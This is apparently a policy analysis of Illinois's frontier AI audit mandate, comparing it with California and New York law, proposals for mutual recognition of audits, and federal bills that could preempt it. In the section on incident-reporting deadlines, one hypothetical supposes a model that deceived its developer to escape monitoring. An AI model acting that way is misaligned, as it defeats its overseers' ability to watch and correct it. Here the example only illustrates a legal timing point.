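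Illinois will also create little demand for audits. If ten developers each paid $1 million for an annual audit, auditors would earn a total of $10 million a year. That could support several specialist teams, so the mandate will probably produce some auditors. But it gives professional bodies much less reason to write a standard, unless other governments copy the requirement.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic may gain

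In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, explains why the company supports the law. He wants states to pass matching laws that together become a de facto national standard, with independent audits among their core elements. But he also warns states against "policy creep" and against highly technical reviews that federal experts could do better. OpenAI therefore supports an audit against its own framework while discouraging states from doing the technical work needed to judge whether that framework is good enough.

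OpenAI has supported some further state rules. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company asked California to strengthen SB 53. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation* reports that OpenAI also backed California bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors.

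Anthropic has changed its position on timing. In 2024 it expected the law to require outside testing eventually, but said it wasn't obvious what standards to use and that the way to learn was to build prototypes. By June 2026, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it was proposing that developers hire an independent evaluator within six months of a law's enactment. The evaluator would judge whether the company's risk report was adequate and its conclusions were right. Anthropic was asking for a faster and more demanding review than the one in Illinois.

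Both companies could gain from the Illinois audit. A signed report may reassure business customers, and rivals that have done less safety work will have to catch up. A mild audit might also reduce the pressure for a stricter one. The audit does little to keep out new competitors, since the revenue threshold exempts them. The companies' interests don't make their arguments wrong, but their support is poor evidence that the audit will be demanding, since it may only mean that they expect to pass.

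### Would a careful company face a penalty?

NetChoice warned that developers would risk penalties of up to $3 million for failing to meet an impossible requirement. The $3 million maximum applies only to repeat violations. It is harder to say whether a developer that hired a reasonable auditor in good faith could face any penalty.

The Illinois General Assembly made developers liable if they fail to get an independent audit "as required by" section 10(d). That section also covers how auditors must work and what competence they need, so the attorney general could argue that an audit by an unqualified firm doesn't count. The Act's good-faith exception covers only a developer's statements about risk and compliance, so CTA was right that the bill lacked a clear safe harbor, at least for choosing an auditor.

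A careful developer still seems unlikely to be penalized. The auditor must follow generally accepted standards, while the developer must retain a competent auditor. The attorney general would have to persuade a court that an audit fell below a standard nobody has written, and courts are reluctant to punish people for breaking rules too vague to understand.

Illinois has dealt with an undefined audit duty before, on a much smaller scale. The statute on random audits of political committees didn't define "audit". According to the Illinois CPA Society (2015), the State Board of Elections accepted a wide range of submissions and said it wouldn't fine a committee that had made a good-faith effort, even if the board needed more information. The attorney general doesn't have to be as lenient with AI developers, but the same leniency would also protect a developer that bought a superficial audit.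 The vague wording is more likely to lead to weak audits than to unfair penalties.

Legislators could give honest companies more certainty without protecting dishonest ones. They could extend the good-faith exception to a developer that sends its auditor's qualifications and proposed method to the emergency management agency before the audit starts, provided the agency doesn't object and the auditor follows the plan.

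### Who is writing the standards

Several bodies have produced or promised something that an Illinois auditor could use.

| Body | Work | Timing | Use in an Illinois audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Government Operations Agency | Criteria for designating IVOs, and working groups to identify standards | Criteria due January 1, 2028 | Could help developers find competent auditors, but each IVO proposes its own methods |
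| AICPA | General attestation standards, with no section on AI | Already in use | Checking whether a company kept precise promises |
| AI Evaluator Forum | AEF-1, a standard for evaluators | Published | Disclosing conflicts of interest |
| International network of ten governments | Guidance on automated tests | Published July 2026 | Checking the quality of some tests |
| NIST and CAISI | Voluntary guidance on incidents and security | Partly published | Assessing those parts of a framework |
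| Illinois emergency management agency | No duty to write an audit standard | No date | Could issue guidance on what an adequate audit involves |

Together these cover much of an audit, but none of them is likely to become a complete standard for frontier safety audits by January 2028. The international board that writes ISAE 3000 began work on its sustainability standard in 2022, finished it in 2024, and gave firms until December 2026 to start using it. If a body began a frontier AI standard in January 2027 and kept the same pace, auditors would start using it in about 2031. By then, developers in Illinois will have had to hire auditors for three yearly audits. Waiting for a finished standard could therefore leave several generations of models unaudited.

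Illinois could improve the first audits before a full professional standard exists. The NYU Stern center suggests that the emergency management agency issue non-binding guidance on what counts as an adequate audit. In a few pages, the agency could recommend reasonable assurance, access to staff, and a check that the company tested the version it released. The agency may lack the expertise to write this alone, but it could use the fees it collects from developers to hire help.

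Legislators have also considered having a public body write the rules. The Illinois General Assembly's *HB4705*, a separate bill with an audit requirement, provided for rulemaking by the attorney general. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have created a board focused on writing auditing standards, according to IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*. Either approach would have addressed NetChoice's complaint that nobody is required to do the preparation. However, HB4705 would have taken effect in January 2027, leaving little time to write rules before the audit requirement began.

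### Could early audits make poor methods permanent?

Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton Accountable AI Lab, called the Illinois bill a positive development but a low baseline. He asked whether such modest standards would lead to stronger ones or "get locked in as the long-term norm". The Act makes lock-in more likely because it doesn't define "generally accepted", so the habits of the first few auditors could become the definition. If three auditors rely on interviews and release forms, a developer may tell a fourth who asks to retest a model that nobody else needed to.

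Other fields support the worry, since poor habits there often lasted until a scandal or a regulator changed them. The EU's child safety audits suggest that a regulator's guidance can be enough to change such habits.

Illinois may be slow to correct poor audit methods. The emergency management agency's first yearly report, with any recommended changes to the Act, is due by January 1, 2029, when few audit reports may be available. The agency probably won't be able to compare a full round of audits until its January 2030 report, and legislators would still have to pass a bill. Unless the agency issues guidance sooner, poor methods could easily last through the audits of 2028, 2029 and 2030.

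Waiting has a similar risk, because developers already set the terms of most outside testing in confidential contracts, and those terms may become the norm. A mandatory audit at least produces a public description of the auditor's method, so critics can see the method they are trying to change.

### Designs between the extremes

CCIA and NetChoice both proposed that Illinois study audits before requiring them. CCIA's model is Virginia's study, which covers whether objective measures of AI risk exist, what standards and methods are available, and what it would cost to oversee auditors. Studying first protects a state from requiring something nobody can do. But Virginia's study concerns whether AI systems meet standards that prevent injury and property damage, which is much harder to assess than whether a company followed its own framework. Researchers could correctly conclude that audits against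 such standards aren't feasible yet, and legislators could wrongly take this as a reason to delay audits of whether companies follow their own frameworks.

A state that studies the audit market before requiring audits could also keep finding that the market isn't ready, because without a requirement nobody has had a reason to build it. If two developers volunteered last year's release records for trial audits, and two teams reviewed each developer's records, the state would learn how often the teams disagreed and why. Legislators could also set a date for the requirement to take effect unless they vote to postpone it.

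A state could make audits voluntary and offer legal benefits to developers whose models are certified. An early version of California's SB 813, published by CalMatters, would have given these developers a presumption of reasonable care. A company with no suitable auditor could stay out, which avoids the impossible choice NetChoice described. The scheme would also give auditors paying customers while they improve their methods.

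The legal benefit has to be large enough to attract developers, but a large benefit is safe only if the certificates are reliable. If a certifier approved a model after an inadequate pathogen test, the people harmed would have to overcome the presumption, which would often require evidence that only the company had. The weaker benefit in California's enacted law is fairer to injured people but gives developers less reason to buy an audit. Under either version, the most careless developers are the least likely to volunteer.

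As a fallback, NetChoice proposed delaying any audit requirement until a study was complete and the "necessary foundational elements" existed. A state could set a more definite condition by requiring audits only once it had approved, say, four independent audit teams. Developers would then have some choice of auditor, and no single auditor could charge whatever it liked.

If the audit duty started only once the state had approved four audit teams, whoever approves the auditors would also control the start date. A slow agency could delay the duty for years, and developers would have a reason to argue that every applicant was unqualified. Audit firms might not invest in getting approved if they couldn't know whether there would ever be a fourth team. Setting a final date would solve most of these problems. The duty would start when the state approves four teams or on January 1, 2029, whichever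 comes first. If auditors were still scarce on that date, the state could spread the audits over the year so the same people could work on several in turn.

A state could require **a narrow audit that widens later**. Illinois already has the narrow audit, in which auditors mainly check whether developers did what they promised. Evidence from those audits could then help a standards body write better criteria. Of the four designs, this one seems the most suitable for frontier AI because auditors can start with factual questions while researchers work on harder ones.

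Starting with a narrow audit fails if the audit never widens, or if the public takes a report that a developer kept its promises as proof of safety. The NYU Stern center wants other states to set substantive standards for frameworks, but the Illinois Act contains no second stage. Legislators could add one that, for example, required auditors from 2031 to judge whether a developer's tests and thresholds were adequate, unless the emergency management agency published its reasons for finding that no sound method existed. Amendments already moved the first stage from 2027 to 2028, and developers would probably lobby to postpone the second, but the agency would have to defend any delay in public.

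## Making several state regimes work together

If nine more states copied the Illinois audit requirement word for word, a developer could need ten signed reports a year on the same pathogen test. So far no other state requires one. More may follow if states take up OpenAI's idea of matching laws, which it calls "reverse federalism", according to MultiState. CSIS also found an audit requirement in a Michigan bill, HB 4668, although it was not close to passing.

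### How much of a patchwork exists

The California, New York and Illinois laws have the same thresholds for computing power and revenue, nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk, and the same list of ten subjects that a framework must address. New York's law originally differed more. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, in its amended form, replaced the original with text close to California's. These are the main differences that remain:

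| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework required from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 |
| What the framework must describe | How the developer "approaches" each subject | "In detail", how the developer "handles" each subject | How the developer "approaches" each subject |
| Deadline for reporting most critical incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
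| Disclosure statement | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |

An auditor checking one developer against all three laws could collect most of the evidence once, because the records of a pathogen test are the same in every state. The auditor's conclusions could still differ by state. A framework with one sentence on cyberattacks might be enough in Illinois but not in New York, which requires detail. If a developer learned on March 1 that a model had deceived it to escape monitoring, and reported this critical incident on March 10, the report would be on time under California's SB 53 but six days late in the other two states.

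A developer can avoid both problems by following the stricter rule everywhere. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) considers the laws similar enough for a single compliance program and reports that OpenAI designed its governance framework to fit all three. The three laws don't appear to conflict so directly that obeying one would mean breaking another, which would be a much worse problem.

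The patchwork is therefore small, but it could grow. New York's regulator may add reporting requirements, and a California department must recommend each year whether to change the definitions in SB 53. California's AB 1 would abandon the shared computing threshold. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes another new California bill, SB 27, which would require developers to publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power between risk mitigation, research and customers. An independent party would have to verify those reports, and would need different evidence from that used in an Illinois audit.

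Because of the overlap, an Illinois audit also has consequences in other states. All three states penalize a developer that breaks its own framework. If an Illinois auditor reports that customers received an untested model, the attorneys general of California and New York can read the published report and sue under their own laws. A first violation could cost the developer up to $1 million in each state. New York's regulator might also use its reporting authority to request the audit report, perhaps with fewer redactions than Illinois officials have to accept.

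### How one state's rule reaches the whole country

The three laws apply to any developer whose models people can use in the state, wherever the company is based. A developer could try to avoid the Illinois audit by blocking users there, but it would lose customers in one of the largest states. If it stays, it can't easily comply for Illinois alone, because it trains a model once and sells it everywhere. If an Illinois audit leads it to run a pathogen test properly, that test also protects people in Texas.

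Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, compares this with the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, which many global companies chose to follow worldwide because running separate systems for each market was impractical. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have effectively set a national compliance standard. That is a fair description of the disclosure rules, on which the states agree, but the national standard for audits depends on Illinois alone.

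Some state officials intended their laws to influence legislation elsewhere. Governor Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

### The cases for variety and for uniformity

States can act while Congress is stuck, and their laws remain as a fallback if it never acts. The law firm Akerman quotes Representative Didech, the Illinois bill's House sponsor, admitting that "the states shouldn't be doing this". He thought a federal approach would be best, but said the technology was moving too fast to wait for Congress.

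States can also learn from one another's attempts. CSIS describes them as laboratories in which the most demanding proposals failed and more modest ones became law. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, and by June 2026 none of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan contained that requirement. But this history mostly shows what legislators were willing to pass rather than what works. AB 1 has already revived a version of the shutdown idea. It would let California's emergency services office order a developer to suspend a model's training, use or release.

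Opponents of state regulation reply that a state's experiment should affect only the people who chose it. Thierer (2025), in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, told a congressional subcommittee that states cannot serve as laboratories when one or two large ones set a rule that companies must follow nationwide. He also argued that state officials lack the technical expertise and classified intelligence that federal officials have. Some governors shared his concern about a patchwork of state rules. Three months before New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act, he quoted her as saying that different rules in each state were no model for inspiring innovation.

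Separate audits could also produce conflicting findings. If one state's auditor called an untested release a material deviation and another's called it minor, the public would have trouble knowing whom to believe.

Thierer is right that one state's choices can affect everybody, but how much this matters depends on the choice. Texans lose little if Illinois makes a company prove that it kept its own promises. They would have more reason to object if a California official could suspend a model they use every day.

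### Whether states can experiment on the same few companies

Akerman expects the Illinois thresholds to cover perhaps a dozen companies, and most of them serve every state. If the Illinois audit makes a developer more careful, its models become safer in Wisconsin too, so comparing the two states can't show whether the audit worked. In Gujarat, by contrast, researchers could compare factories under different audit systems because each factory had its own pollution to measure.

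States can still compare ways of auditing. In Illinois, developers will choose their auditors. In California, the state may assign evaluators, and Virginia may have licensed auditors. If an Illinois auditor and a California evaluator examined the same release and only one found a violation, both states would learn something about their methods. But officials would have to compare the full findings, and Illinois officials have no clear right to see an unredacted audit report. Without such comparisons, the states would pay for duplicate audits and learn very little from them.

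### What duplication would cost

Suppose ten states each require an audit, a full audit costs one unit, and 80 percent of the work is the same in every state. Ten separate audits would cost 10 units. If one auditor did the common work once and wrote a supplement for each state, the total would be:

0.8 + (10 × 0.2) = 2.8

At roughly $1 million per audit, the developer would pay $2.8 million instead of $10 million. The reduction in staff may matter more because auditors are scarce. If auditing ten developers for one state takes 27 people a year, ten separate state systems would need about 270 people, while shared audits would need about 75.

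The supplements account for 2 of the 2.8 units, so states can save the most by reducing their differences. The total would fall to 1.45 units if 95 percent of the work were common, and rise to 5.5 if only half were.

The drawback of sharing is that ten states would rely on one auditor. In the earlier sampling example, an auditor who examined 25 of the 60 decisions had a 19 percent chance of missing all three violations. Two auditors with separate samples of 25 would both miss all three about 4 percent of the time. But one auditor could do nearly as well with a sample of 38, which is less work than two samples of 25. A second auditor would be more useful for checking judgments, such as whether the pathogen test was any good. States could get much of that benefit by paying another team to repeat part of a few audits each year.

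### What Illinois and California can already accept

Under section 17 of the Illinois Act, a developer may comply with certain federal rules instead of the Act itself. The Illinois General Assembly told the state's emergency management agency to designate federal laws, regulations or guidance documents that meet four conditions. One condition only clarifies that incident reports under the federal rule don't have to go to Illinois. The other three are that the federal rule must:

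- set standards for reporting critical incidents that are substantially equivalent to the Act's, or stricter
- aim to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk in substantially equivalent ways
- require independent audits that are substantially equivalent, or stricter

A developer that chooses this route has to tell the agency. Breaking the federal rule then becomes a violation of the Illinois Act. Akerman notes that the Illinois attorney general could therefore enforce federal requirements that the federal government has decided not to enforce.

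California and New York also accept equivalent federal rules, but only for incident reporting. The Illinois provision covers the whole Act, but its audit condition makes it harder to use. The federal document must require audits, so voluntary guidance probably wouldn't qualify. The condition is also stricter than Illinois's own audit requirement, because the federal audit must cover incident reporting and the Illinois audit doesn't.

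Illinois can't accept another state's law under section 17, which mentions only federal documents. If New York copied the Illinois audit requirement, a developer with a clean New York audit would still need an Illinois one. But the Illinois audit provision doesn't stop the developer from hiring one auditor for both or the auditor from reusing evidence. The auditor could even sign one report with a separate conclusion for each state, provided it contained everything Illinois requires. States can therefore get most of the savings from shared audits without changing the Illinois Act. Illinois legislators would have to add state laws to section 17 before another state's audit could replace an Illinois one. That change wouldn't help anyone yet, because neither California nor New York requires an audit.

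California's SB 813 has broader wording. According to the text on GovBuddy, the Government Operations Agency must align its criteria for IVOs, the auditors it designates, with existing audit standards as far as practicable. It must also try to avoid duplicate obligations, including by accepting reports and audits prepared for "substantially similar requirements" if they also meet California's. The clause isn't limited to federal or Californian work, so if Virginia starts licensing auditors, a firm could submit Virginia's review of its methods when it applies to become an IVO.

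This helps auditors more than developers, because SB 813 doesn't require any developer to be audited. The reuse clause also applies only to the requirements in its own section. If California made audits compulsory, legislators would need to write a similar clause for that requirement.

### Common text and common standards

Copying a law is the easiest way for states to coordinate, and the three states have already copied definitions. But copying the Illinois audit provision unchanged would multiply audits, because it requires the auditor to check compliance with "this Section", which in each copy would mean that state's own law. To avoid this, each copy would need a clause accepting audit work done for other states. Legislators could also copy mistakes, such as letting developers redact the version of the audit report that goes to state officials.

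Auditors would be more consistent if every state required them to follow the same named standard, such as a future section of the accountants' attestation standards written for frontier AI. An auditor could then take the same approach to sampling and evidence in all ten states. No one has written such a standard, however, and legislators would also have to decide how to handle revisions. Courts in some states don't allow a legislature to adopt a private body's future revisions in advance, so those states would have to approve each new edition.

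### How accountants work across state lines

Mutual recognition means one state accepts an auditor or an audit approved under another state's rules. Accountant licensing in the United States shows how this can work for people. States have licensed accountants separately since New York began in 1896, so without mutual recognition, accountants could have needed a new license in every state where they had a client.

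The states first agreed on how to test accountants' competence. The profession's national body offered a uniform exam in 1917, and by the early 1950s every state used it. Each state still issued its own licenses, but passing the exam meant the same thing in every state.

Practice across state lines took much longer. From the late 1990s, the profession and the state boards promoted a model law based on "substantial equivalency". If an accountant's home state required the exam, a year of experience and 150 semester hours of study, other states could let the accountant work there without a second license. Nearly every state now allows this, usually with no notice or fee. In return, visiting accountants accept the authority of the local board, so the Illinois board can discipline an Ohio accountant for bad work in Illinois.

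The system needs maintenance because states can still change their requirements. In 2025 Ohio and several other states passed laws letting candidates replace the fifth year of study with a second year of experience. Other states then had to revise their rules so that these accountants could keep working across state lines.

AI auditors have no common exam like the one accountants take. Illinois will accept any auditor with "demonstrated competence", and a California IVO designation would be useful evidence of that, but the two states haven't agreed on what a competent auditor should be able to do. If California tested its IVO applicants on an invented case file, Illinois and Virginia could adopt the same test and passing score. Because frontier audits need so few people, setting up a common exam shouldn't take the decades it took accountants.

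### How insurance regulators share reports

State insurance regulators recognize one another's reports. An insurer may sell policies in all fifty states, but its home state usually leads the examination of its finances. Since 1871 the commissioners have coordinated through what is now the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). The NAIC writes model laws, which state legislatures may adopt, change or ignore. Insurers file their accounts on its standard forms.

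This arrangement depends on the quality of the home state's regulator. After several large insurers failed in the 1980s, a congressional committee criticized state supervision, and a federal takeover looked possible. In 1990 the NAIC began to accredit state regulators. Reviewers check whether a state has passed the necessary laws, employs enough qualified staff and examines insurers properly, with a full review every five years. Under the NAIC's model law on examinations, a state may accept another state's report only if an accredited regulator did the examination or took part in it. New York lost its accreditation in 1993 after its legislature failed to pass some of the required laws.

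A similar rule for AI would let a state accept an audit report only from a state that checked its auditors' work. Illinois would not qualify today, because its Act doesn't assign anyone to inspect audits. The home-state rule would also need changing, because most leading developers are based in California, which would then oversee most audits despite not requiring them. States could instead agree on a lead state for each developer, chosen from those that require audits.

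AI regulators should avoid a weakness in the insurance system. The NAIC's members are public officials, but it is a private organization that gets much of its income from insurers, through fees and payments for services. A body that oversaw AI auditors would need money that developers couldn't threaten to withhold. New York and Illinois already charge large developers for the cost of administering their laws, and each could put part of that money toward a shared inspection team.

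States can also create a joint body with binding powers. Most states have joined a compact, a formal agreement between states, whose commission approves life insurance and similar products for all members at once. California and New York have not joined. In 2020 the Colorado Supreme Court held that the state's legislators couldn't let the commission override a state statute. The case concerned a policy that excluded suicides for two years, when Colorado law allowed only one. An AI commission would face similar limits, and it would achieve little without California and New York. A shared exam and a shared inspection team seem more realistic.

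### The limit on burdening interstate commerce

Coordination may also help state laws survive in court. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce between the states. Courts infer from this that states may not burden such commerce too heavily, even if Congress has passed no law, a limit known as the dormant Commerce Clause. A state usually may not favor its own businesses over those from other states. Under the 1970 case *Pike v. Bruce Church*, even a neutral law can fail if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits.

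The leading recent case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on the sale of pork from pigs kept in cruel confinement, although most of the affected farms were in other states. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, stress that farmers could change all their operations, set aside some for California, or stop selling there. Four dissenting justices thought the producers had a plausible case, pointing to a 9.2 percent rise in costs and to effects on farmers who might sell nothing in California. Six of the nine justices wanted to keep the *Pike* test.

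Perault and Ramaswamy, who work for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, argue that laws such as New York's could make a company in Seattle or Austin publish policies about work done entirely outside New York. A developer that banned New Yorkers from using its model might still be liable, because users can easily get around the ban. They were discussing the RAISE Act before its amendment, and many of their complaints concern small companies, which the Illinois audit exempts. Their point about developers' limited choices is stronger, because a developer can't sensibly train a separate model for Illinois the way a farmer can raise some pigs for California.

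Akerman expects the Illinois Act to survive in court because it treats local and outside companies alike, covers only the largest developers, and serves the compelling purpose of preventing mass casualties. In *Ross*, the Supreme Court also urged "extreme caution" before courts strike down state laws that don't discriminate. Akerman adds that section 17 reduces the risk of fragmentation, but the section does little in practice until a federal rule requires audits. It also may not protect the Act from Congress or the White House. KPMG (2026) considers it unclear whether the option to follow federal rules will protect state laws from preemption.

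Cost also favors Illinois. For a company with $500 million in revenue, a $1 million audit costs 0.2 percent of revenue. That is far below the 9.2 percent increase that wasn't enough to defeat California's pork law, though that figure measured an increase in costs, not a share of revenue. Ten separate audits would cost the company 2 percent of revenue and would be harder to defend, especially if the states' requirements conflicted. Shared audits with ten supplements would cost about 0.6 percent.

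State laws that control conduct in other states remain at greater risk of being struck down. In 2025 a federal appeals court struck down a Minnesota law on drug prices because it controlled sales outside the state. A California order suspending a model's training in Texas would be more vulnerable to the same challenge than a requirement to publish an audit report.

Congress could remove the uncertainty. In 1945 it expressly left insurance regulation to the states, which protected their laws from most challenges of this kind. It could do the same for AI audits, or write the rules itself.

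## What federal law would add or displace

Congress could supply much of what the Illinois mandate lacks, including an agency that approves auditors and can read their full reports, but it could also cancel the mandate. The most detailed federal proposal would do both, cancelling the mandate first.

### What federal agencies can do now

CAISI tests AI models when developers agree to it. Neither CAISI nor its parent agency, NIST, can require an outside audit, reject an unqualified auditor or demand the auditor's report, and neither has written an auditing standard for frontier AI.

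An executive order of June 2, 2026 promised a voluntary program for testing models before release. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a program led by the National Security Agency that evaluates how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The program does not audit developers, so a model could pass even if its developer had skipped the pathogen test it promised in its framework.

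Little else about the program is public. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that officials reviewed the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others on August 4, but that the White House had no plans to release it. Smaller developers disliked the secrecy, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). In September, the advocacy group ARI (2026) published a coalition letter asking President Trump to release the framework. Until he does, an auditor can't sensibly use it as criteria for a public report, because readers wouldn't know what the company had passed.

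The government can also stop a release without such a program. On June 12 it used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model. Bullock calls this a de facto licensing regime, built on powers that Congress never designed for frontier AI.

In December 2026 the White House went further and asked for audits. Six companies that had signed a voluntary accord with it (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) agreed on December 3 to hire an external auditor by the end of the month "to monitor model safety", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They have until January 31, 2027 to put in place minimum standards for their internal controls, so they may hire the auditors a month before the standards exist. Stan (2026) notes in *White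 House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish.

Critics complained that Illinois left its required audits undefined, but the state gave 18 months' notice, while the White House accord gave four weeks. The accord could still help Illinois, because some auditors will have spent a year working inside frontier AI companies before the state's audit requirement takes effect.

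### The Great American AI Act draft

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a much fuller plan for comment as a discussion draft, which they had not introduced as a bill. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) would turn CAISI into a regulator that licenses auditors as IVOs, and would require every large frontier developer to hire one.

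| | Illinois Act | Federal draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves the auditor | Nobody | CAISI, through a license |
| What the auditor judges | Whether the developer complied | Compliance, and whether its safeguards are adequate |
| How often | Every year | Every six months, or more often if CAISI requires it |
| Access | Materials | Materials, staff and systems |
| Officials with a right to the unredacted report | None | CAISI |
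| What the public sees | A redacted report | CAISI's summaries of findings across companies |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million per violation for each day it continues |

The draft would fix several problems with the Illinois audit. If an auditor found that a filter against pathogen requests didn't work, CAISI could read the details. The auditor would have to describe any important limits on its access and tell CAISI within seven days if new information undermined an earlier finding. CAISI could also order an extra audit after a serious incident, or to check another auditor's findings.

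Bullock thinks the power to write detailed rules is the draft's biggest advantage. He expects auditors under the Illinois Act to compete to cause developers the least trouble. The draft would require CAISI to set minimum requirements for audits and rules on conflicts of interest. Developers would still choose and pay their auditors, but only from a list, and CAISI could remove auditors from it.

#### What counts as adequate

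The hardest part of the federal audit would be judging whether safeguards are adequate. Obernolte and Trahan define acceptable safeguards as those that ensure a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a model would bring $20 billion in benefits and could contribute to a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The two sides balance when the chance of catastrophe is 2 percent:

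$20 billion ÷ $1 trillion = 0.02

The model would pass at a probability of 1 percent and fail at 3 percent, but nobody can currently estimate such a probability that precisely. The definition also allows a more profitable model to pose more danger. NetChoice's complaint about "unreasonable catastrophic risk" did not fit the Illinois Act, but it would be a fair objection to this definition.

The same definition governs licensing. CAISI could license an auditor only after finding every element of the auditor's plan adequate to ensure acceptable safeguards in the models it audits, and would have to revoke the license if those models turned out to lack them. Read literally, this standard might disqualify every applicant. CAISI would probably read it more generously, but a rejected applicant or a reluctant developer could challenge that reading in court.

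#### Money and enforcement

The draft authorizes $100 million a year for CAISI for fiscal years 2027 to 2029, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money. Overseeing auditors is one of CAISI's 27 listed duties, which also include detecting synthetic content and studying chip supply chains. CAISI could charge auditors and large developers fees to recover its costs, which would make the audit program less dependent on yearly budgets.

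A developer would face penalties for failing to hire an auditor or give the auditor access, but Bullock notes that the developer might not have to fix anything the auditor found. It would have to tell CAISI how it planned to respond and include the auditor's signed opinion on whether the plan was adequate. If the plan was inadequate, CAISI would know but would have no clear power to correct it.

The draft also protects licensed auditors from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless a victim proves willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. This might make more firms willing to conduct audits. But CAISI would be almost the only check on careless auditors, so the protection makes sense only if CAISI regularly inspects audits.

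### What would happen to the Illinois audit

The draft would stop states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warns that this could displace the Illinois, California and New York frontier laws. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* also predicts that the clause would affect such laws most.

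Illinois could argue for keeping part of its audit, because the draft would leave in place state laws on what happens when a model is released or afterward. An auditor might still check whether the filters worked for customers. But the draft defines development to include testing a model and deciding whether it is safe enough to release, so Illinois probably could not have an auditor review the pathogen test or the executive's approval.

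Rewording the Illinois Act as a law about released products probably wouldn't save it from preemption. Bullock expects courts to judge a law by what it does, as the Supreme Court did in *National Meat Association v. Harris*. California had banned the sale of certain pork, and the Court held that the ban in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated, which federal law reserved for federal regulators. By the same reasoning, a rule regulates development if a developer can obey it only by changing its tests before release.

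In return, Illinois's attorney general could opt in to receive the federal audit reports and sue developers for violations. The reports might include more information about a company than the Illinois Act entitles him to. But the draft doesn't require anyone to publish the individual reports, so the public would learn less than under the Illinois Act.

### A gap before the first federal audits

The draft's ban on state laws has no delayed start, while developers would have a year to hire a federal auditor. Suppose the draft became law unchanged on July 1, 2027:

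- **July 1, 2027:** States must stop enforcing their laws on model development.
- **August 30, 2027:** The Commerce Department must have set up the new CAISI.
- **November 30, 2027:** The department must have appointed a director, if it took all the time allowed for both steps.
- **January 1, 2028:** The Illinois audit duty would have begun.
- **July 1, 2028:** Developers must have published a federal framework and hired a licensed auditor.
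- **July 1, 2030:** The federal audit duty and the ban on state laws both expire.

Even if everything went to plan, developers could go without an auditor for the first six months of 2028. They could also go a year without any legal duty to follow a safety framework, because the ban would suspend the existing duties in California and New York. Federal transparency reports on new models would start immediately and fill part of the gap.

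The plan could easily fall behind schedule. A director appointed on November 30 would have seven months to propose rules, consider public comments, review applications and license several auditors. The draft sets no deadline for the licensing rules. If CAISI had licensed nobody by July 1, 2028, developers would in theory owe up to $1 million a day for failing to hire a licensed auditor, even though there were none to hire. A court would probably refuse to impose the penalty, but the audits still wouldn't happen.

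The draft allows time for only four rounds of audits, one every six months, before it expires. CAISI would have barely learned which methods worked before Congress had to decide whether to renew the program.

### Two FRONTIER Acts and two rivals

On July 23, 2026, Obernolte, Trahan and four other representatives introduced part of the draft as the FRONTIER Act, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that their aims included uniform national standards for audits.

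This first version would have displaced state laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on frontier audits, transparency or incident reporting, according to MLex (2026). Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best* describes the clause as covering new state laws. If "new" means passed after the federal law, Illinois could keep its audit requirement but might not be able to improve it, for instance by giving officials the unredacted report. If "new" means any duty that federal law doesn't already impose, the existing Illinois requirement could be displaced too.

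Trahan has since revised the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the new version with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. None of the three would displace stronger state laws, and Hashim et al. call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. The table summarizes what is known about each proposal as of early December 2026.

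| Proposal | Who checks developers | Federal standards | Who approves the auditors | Start | State laws | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | IVOs | Minimum requirements for audits, set by CAISI | CAISI | Auditor hired within a year | Bars laws on model development for three years | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER, July version | Independent auditors | Uniform national standards for audits | – | – | Displaces "new" duties, including audits | Introduced in the House; stalled by September |
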